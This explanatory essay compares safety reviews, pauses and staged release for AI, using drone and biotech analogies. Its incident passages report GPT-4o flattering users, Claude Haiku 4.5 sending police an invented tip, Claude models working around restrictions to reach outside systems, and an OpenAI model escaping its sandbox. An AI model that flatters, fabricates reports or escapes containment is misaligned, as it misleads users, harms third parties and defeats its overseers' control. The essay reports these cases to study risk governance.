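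The tests may not give a clear answer. In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for such weapons.

The developer also has to test its safeguards. These may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations for such requests. A red team tests the safeguards by trying to get harmful answers out of the system. A safeguard that passes can still fail later. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier.

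Some developers then let outsiders check their work, but how much the outsiders learn depends on what the developer shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They had only Anthropic's report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

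Developers publish some of the results in system cards and risk reports. A system card describes the tests on a particular release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers topics including dangerous abilities, cheating on tasks, and signs of misalignment, meaning that a model's aims differ from those its developer intended. A risk report gives a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are overall. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

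Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. The drone company needs a regulator's permission at this point, but an AI developer mostly makes the decision itself. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

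### What the law requires

The European Union and California have written safety frameworks into their rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

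California's law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues noted in December 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise little, because a developer that has promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise.

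### Dangers missing from the list

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified. A company could, for example, commit to giving a red team several weeks to test each new model without a list of topics. Without such a search, a framework can omit a hazard, as an auditor's risk matrix can.

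These scores measure written commitments, so a company may search more widely than its framework suggests. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of the raters, so a low score partly shows how far a company is from its critics' ideal. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks were also vague about how much risk is acceptable, and every company scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. European drone operators, by contrast, have a numerical target. Several AI developers defined risk relative to their competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

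*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains why criteria for acceptable risk matter. In established risk management, an organisation sets these criteria before it starts looking for risks. It then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and keeps reducing them until they are acceptable. A developer without criteria can still identify, analyse and reduce risks, but it can't tell when it has reduced them enough.

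Ziosi and colleagues include this decision in their survey of unresolved problems and deliberately propose no solution. Scientists don't agree on enough of the underlying facts, and most existing AI standards were designed for systems with a narrow purpose. Even if there were a numerical limit, developers would struggle to show they had met it, because rare behaviour is hard to forecast.

### The update that flattered its users

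On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

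The update had generally done well on automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users, and their reactions, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

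OpenAI has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people tend to like flattery. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings when it tests a model on users. If those ratings favour flattery, the training produces a model that flatters, and that model then passes the test.

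OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Engineers often miss faults of this kind when they examine one part at a time.

OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Its staff had discussed it for a while, and its published rules for how models should behave discouraged it. But the company hadn't tested for it, and it overruled testers who said something was "slightly off". That complaint is vague, and a company that stopped every release over one like it would release very little, but OpenAI could have held the update for a few days to find out what the testers meant.

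OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so flattery could now do more harm. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test that required the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the investigators.

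According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not told the model to avoid submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently thought about what could go wrong on a live website but had not foreseen a false tip. A HAZOP team might have foreseen it by applying the guide word "other than" to the step "model fills in a form" and asking what would happen if the contents were false and the reader believed them.

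Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came before the discovery, so better monitoring would have shortened it much more than faster reporting.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a software flaw on an outside server and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model works around an obstacle to its task instead of stopping.

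Anthropic had considered that its models might misbehave, but it lacked reliable monitoring. In its August risk report, it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". After these cases, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Anthropic tested new software on the known cases and it blocked them all, but this is weak evidence that it would block cases the engineers haven't seen.

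These actions took place during tests and internal use, so the harm occurred before release. A test that gives a model access to the open internet is already a small deployment, and the owners of the websites had not agreed to take part.

Such incidents can also be hard to find afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some records. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January. A search of 481 million records then found nothing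 else as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The control was well designed but not in place, a gap that an auditor's walkthrough is meant to reveal. The fourth case came to light only because of the prospect of an outside review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later check of internal tests found more such mistakes, though none had led to a break-in.

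### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

AI developers increasingly use AI to develop AI. If each model helps build a stronger one, progress could become too fast for anyone to design safeguards in time. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

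The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy uses it in a company-wide threshold. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

METR saw a private version of the August report that was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

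The public wording understated the speed-up, though it wasn't false, because readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also judges that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

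Anthropic had anticipated this hazard, set a threshold for it and measured it. It then publicly played down an uncomfortable result, but did not overrule it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found a different weakness in the earlier February 2026 edition: it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though the conclusion could still have been true.

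The measurements were too rough to support a strict threshold at a twofold speedup. By October 2026, most of the METR team believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on what the analysts assumed about task difficulty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

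With this much uncertainty, a company at 1.97 has almost as much reason to act as one at 2.03. It would be safer to add the safeguards unless the evidence clearly shows the model is below the threshold. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

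Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement, which can also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

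### A feared effect that did not appear

Developers can also fear an effect that turns out to be small or absent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model that answers written questions well may not be much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

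A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose it had two equal groups, and half of the people without AI succeeded. If AI raised the share to 60%, the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. AI models have also become much more capable since mid-2025, and the trial doesn't show how much they would help a trained biologist.

The result does not make Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 a mistake. The company had to decide nine months before it came out, and guarding against a danger can be sensible even if the danger later proves small.

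Like accident records, a list of known AI cases overrepresents misses relative to successes. If a classifier blocks a request for help with a weapon, nobody knows whether the person would have succeeded with that help. A developer that cancels a release has little reason to announce it, but millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them.

Developers could correct some of this bias by reporting near misses, in which a review or safeguard stopped something just in time. Few governments are ready to collect them. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues examined, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

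## What does waiting provide that a review cannot?

A review can use only what people know, or can find out, before the decision. A delay gives them time to learn more, which is most valuable when they can't undo the decision.

Suppose the drone company has developed a coating that keeps rain out of its aircraft. If the coating is harmless, it will earn €10 million a year for two years, until something better replaces it. But there is a 10% chance that it washes off and permanently poisons the city's groundwater, at a total cost of €100 million.

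### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions like this for natural land that someone wants to develop. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. A conventional analysis compares the average result of building now with the average result of never building. It leaves out the option of waiting to learn what the forest is worth. Builders who wait can still clear the forest next year, but they can't restore it once it is cleared.

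For the coating, in millions of euros:

Use it now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Wait a year and learn the truth: 0.9 × 10 = 9

If the company waits, it gives up a year's earnings but never poisons the groundwater. Waiting is worth €1 million more on average, even though the coating is probably harmless. This result doesn't depend on the company being risk-averse, because the calculation gives losses and gains equal weight.

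Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the advantage comes entirely from learning. The value of learning is the difference between two averages:

value of learning = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning

If the company knows before the second year whether the coating is harmless, it uses the coating only if it is, and earns €9 million on average. If it has to choose without knowing, using the coating would lose €1 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so it does best to do nothing and earn zero. Learning is therefore worth €9 million to a company that has waited. If the company learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth zero, and it would have done better to use the coating at once.

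It's less clear how much this matters in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, found few estimates of the value of waiting. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people implicitly wanted compensation for committing now instead of learning for another year, equal to more than 75% of what the clean-up was worth to them. But in a study of Costa Rican forests, the value of waiting mattered much less than how to price the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

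Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't recover but allow warming they may be unable to reverse.

### How good must a review be to replace waiting?

Now suppose the company can have the coating reviewed immediately. The reviewers catch a share *d* of harmful coatings and never reject a harmless one. On average, the review is worth:

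0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 100 = 18 − 10(1 − d)

This is more than the €9 million from waiting if *d* is above 10%. Even a poor review is better than waiting in this case, because it saves a year's earnings and the possible loss is fairly small. If the loss is €1 billion, the review is worth 18 − 100(1 − *d*) million euros, and it has to catch more than 91% of harmful coatings to be better than waiting.

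| Choice | Average result if the loss is €100 million | Average result if the loss is €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Use the coating now | 8 | −82 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Review that catches 10% | 9 | −72 |
| Review that catches 60% | 14 | −22 |
| Review that catches 91% | 17.1 | 9 |

Each time the loss grows tenfold, the share of harmful coatings that the reviewers can acceptably miss falls by a factor of ten, from 90% to 9% to 0.9%.

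When researchers compared hazard studies with real accidents and incidents, the studies had identified between half and two thirds of what went wrong. A review that caught 60% of harmful coatings would be better than waiting if the loss was below €225 million. This comparison is rough, because the share of causes a team finds in a chemical plant isn't the share of dangerous products it would stop. Still, it suggests that ordinary reviews can replace waiting when the worst outcome is a large financial loss, but not when it is a catastrophe.

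False alarms make a review less attractive. If the loss is €100 million and the reviewers catch 60% of harmful coatings but reject more than 28% of harmless ones, the company would do better to wait.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year would reveal every harmful coating. If waiting would also miss some, the review doesn't have to catch as many to match it. With a loss of €1 billion, the review has to come within nine percentage points of the share waiting would catch. But if both would miss many harmful coatings, the company should drop the coating, because a review that catches less than 82% leaves it worse off than never using the coating.

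How much a company learns by waiting depends on where the knowledge comes from. If another city already uses the coating and will test its groundwater next spring, the drone company only has to wait. If nobody is studying the coating, the company will learn nothing from a year's delay unless somebody pays a chemist to test it. If the chemist needs only a week, the company can make the test part of its review and avoid most of the delay. And if the coating breaks down only after months of sunlight and traffic fumes over a real city, the company may not find out until it flies some coated drones.

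### Learning with time, or learning through use

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI, and they disagree about whether people should adopt it slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

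In one model of technology adoption, people become more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. One example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it happens after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. In the model, it is best for the industries with the least potential for harm to adopt first and for the others to follow as confidence grows. When the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

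If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is this slow despite the improvement because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. And if its benefits are growing nearly as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses little of the benefit. The result holds only when the possible damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the numbers are hugely uncertain, so "40 years" is an illustration, not a forecast.

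Unregulated companies would adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow them all down but couldn't change the order in which they adopt it. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for a democracy, so that company might be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last.

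The model supports slowing deployment but not development. It assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whatever anyone does, so a regulator can affect only how many industries use it.

The model also assumes that people learn about harm at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn about harm only through use.

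Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 25% chance that it is harmful and also does 50 of damage every year it is in use. People can withdraw it at any time. The first year of use loses 2.5 on average (10 − 0.25 × 50), but people learn from it whether the technology is harmful. They keep it for a second year only if it is harmless, which is worth 7.5 on average (0.75 × 10). Over both years they gain 5 on average, so they should adopt the technology even though they expect to lose in the first year. If they waited instead, they would delay the benefits and learn nothing about the harm.

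The argument changes if people can't withdraw the technology. Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology given the present odds, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn about harm | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
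| Without using it | No change | Optimists should adopt more slowly, pessimists should not change |

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Gans also finds that an optimist should slow down before an irreversible step. They differ mainly on how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to remove them. Gans points out that a laboratory test might show that chatbots make assessment harder but fail to reveal the personalised teaching that develops over the years.

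Gans's case for speed is weakest for technologies that become entrenched, because of the dilemma of control. He suggests investing in ways to limit the damage afterwards and keeping alternative designs in development. He also notes that a delay needs policies to ensure that learning happens.

### Staged release

A middle course is staged release, in which people introduce a technology in small steps and check for harm before each larger one. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries may use the technology freely and others must wait until a set date.

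*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. The scientists and companies developing a technology often know the most about it, but they have little reason to report their beliefs honestly to a regulator who may want less development than they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that protects the regulator best in the worst case, and find that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, can achieve this.

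Suppose the coating's harm appears only in use, and the company coats a tenth of its drones in the first year. If the coating is harmless, the company earns €1 million that year and €10 million the next. If it is harmful, the damage is €10 million instead of €100 million. As long as the trial reveals the truth, it is worth:

0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9

This is better than the €8 million from coating every drone at once. The advantage is much greater if coating every drone could cause a loss of €1 billion. Coating one drone in a hundred would then be worth about €8.1 million, while coating them all would lose €82 million on average.

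The trial, like the company's first small depot, may be too small to reveal the harm. If the possible loss is €1 billion, a trial on one drone in a hundred has to reveal about 92% of harmful coatings, or the company would do better to drop the idea. A chemist may well detect traces of poison from a few drones, but a rare side effect would be much easier to miss.

A trial also has to limit the damage, which isn't possible for every technology. A new microbe that escapes from one laboratory could spread as far as one that escapes from a hundred.

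### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced that possibility in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that carried tumour genes. A colleague worried that such genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

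In July 1974, Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Their colleagues complied, though many protested. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 from the news media.

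The participants at Asilomar learned little about how dangerous the experiments were. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate and expected early estimates of risk to be partly intuitive. They still recommended resuming most of the research, with containment to match the estimated risk. This ranged from ordinary precautions for minimal-risk work, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating, to air locks, filtered air and exit showers for high-risk work. They recommended postponing a few kinds of experiment altogether, such as copying DNA that contained genes for toxins.

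The pause was more useful for building controls. In workshops during their free time at Asilomar, participants planned safer bacteria for these experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For others, researchers also had to test the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

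Scientists then learned about the risk by doing experiments behind these barriers. Within a few years, the experiments showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules. This was closer to staged release than to waiting for an answer, except that the scientists limited the possible damage by containing the microbes rather than keeping the trial small.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists had by then carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Both had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, so they had a reason to judge it favourably. Most experiments were unregulated by 1995, so strict containment can't be the only reason for the good safety record.

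The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately excluded the ethics of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because most applications seemed remote. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, acknowledges that critics also faulted the conference for ignoring biological warfare and the environmental effects of genetically modified crops. Berg and Singer add that very few participants foresaw how widely the technology would spread. Seven months of waiting had taught people almost nothing about its social effects, as one would expect if those effects appear mainly through use.

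The moratorium seems to have set research back only modestly. Seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and almost two years between the letter and the American guidelines. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly". Useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer attribute this to unexpected difficulties in manipulating genes. They also think caution benefited scientists, because governments avoided more restrictive laws. In hindsight, the moratorium guarded against a danger that was very small or absent, but nobody could have known this in 1974.

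Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes. The scientists at Asilomar had raised the alarm about their own work and reached agreement before an entrenched opposition had formed. Disputes that involve large commercial interests or religious beliefs are harder to settle in a three-day meeting.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, biologists make dangerous viruses easier to spread or more deadly to find out how they might evolve in nature. In October 2014, the US government paused its funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause followed safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*. Critics also feared that someone could use an enhanced virus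 as a weapon.

Chemistry World's *NIH resumes funding for research to create more dangerous pathogens* says the funding pause "was supposed to be" temporary. It lasted three years and two months, ending on 19 December 2017 with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The main result of the pause was a new review procedure, which the government had made a condition for ending it. *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (BioCentury, 2017) reports that an independent panel must assess a proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics before the health department considers it. Asilomar had left out ethics. NIH later reported that two proposals had gone through the process.

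The framework is for judging proposals one at a time, and doesn't settle whether research of this kind is worth the risk in general. Experts also told CIDRAP, in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that the framework left open how scientists should publish their findings. The same paper might help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another make a weapon.

It is also harder to learn from experience here than it was with recombinant DNA. If laboratories carried out 100 such experiments without an escape, the escape rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% confidence bound given by the rule of three), and a single escape could start a pandemic. A few years without an escape would therefore be a poor reason to relax the controls.

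The pause first set back scientists, some of whom were relieved when they could resume their experiments. The public may have lost out too, because NIH considers the work important for developing defences against fast-changing viruses. The pause applied only to federal funding, so laboratories with other funding could have continued. If some did, the United States accepted some of the drawbacks of a slowdown without removing the danger.

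## Can reviews replace a slowdown in AI development?

AI companies once hoped that reviews alone could determine how fast to develop AI. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities during development, and to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Perfect tests would remove the need to choose between reviews and a slowdown, because the reviews would slow development exactly when it became dangerous.

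### A pause with a trigger

Anthropic made this promise in its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy ("scaling" means training ever more capable models). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures.

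Supporters of responsible scaling policies saw them as a pause triggered by evaluation results. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, complained that people who called for a pause had no coherent policy, and offered "evaluation-gated scaling" as one. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic but was writing independently, called it the most effective way he knew to implement a pause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also supports these policies, but predicts that voluntary commitments won't contain the risks adequately. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that such policies make a pause more likely if a company can't build its protections in time, but that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation.

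The critics Leahy and Gabe wanted all progress towards AI with general human-level abilities to stop, and objected that responsible scaling policies suggested there was an acceptable way to continue. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) argued that the policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and gave a misleadingly rosy picture.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one critic pointed out that a company could have good tests for every problem anyone had thought of and still miss the one that caused a catastrophe. Hubinger agreed. He put his hope in future tests that would require developers to understand a model well enough to notice unknown faults, but said nobody could run such tests yet. The critic also feared that companies would reinterpret their promises when it mattered most and keep going.

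### How the promise ended

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the promise had always had an escape clause. At first, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely ever to pause.

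One reason for the change was that the tests didn't give clear answers. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

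Anthropic also argued that it couldn't build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Meanwhile, the US government had done little about AI safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

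The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Penalising American companies for disclosing weak financial controls created the same problem.

Anthropic credits the trigger with pushing it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But a policy can be good at getting companies to build safeguards without being good at slowing development. The new version of Anthropic's policy keeps the existing safeguards, adds regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and turns the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked this at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry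 that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

A company that pauses still has to decide when to resume. In 2026, OpenAI stopped internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox to upload its work to a code-sharing site, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI restored limited access weeks later, after testing new monitoring on records of past misbehaviour. The new monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

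*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI had published no standard for deciding whether its new monitoring was enough. The paper reviews company policies and related research, and finds many precise conditions for taking action but almost none for resuming. The new monitoring may well have been adequate, but without a standard set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resumed because the model was safe enough or because staff wanted it back.

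### What people proposed in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

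The term "pacing" soon became popular without an agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when institutions can't keep up. Leicht warns that the lack of an agreed meaning lets supporters claim benefits that wouldn't materialise and opponents attack measures nobody wants.

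In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026) quotes the main proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access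 of an employee. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

Most of this is a stronger form of review, and the power to block resembles Anthropic's old promise, except that the government decides when to stop. That removes one weakness of the promise, because a company that stops under a law knows that its American competitors face the same rule. It is still hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

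The plan has critics on both sides. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, but a wait that applies only to frontier models would mainly affect Anthropic and its biggest competitors.

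Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, tests and embedded evaluators but thinks the plan is far too weak. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for systems much more capable than today's.

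### The case against pacing by safety case

Under one popular proposal, a developer must produce a safety case before it deploys a model, and must halt development if outside auditors find the safety case unconvincing. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026, AI Futures Project) argues against relying on this proposal.

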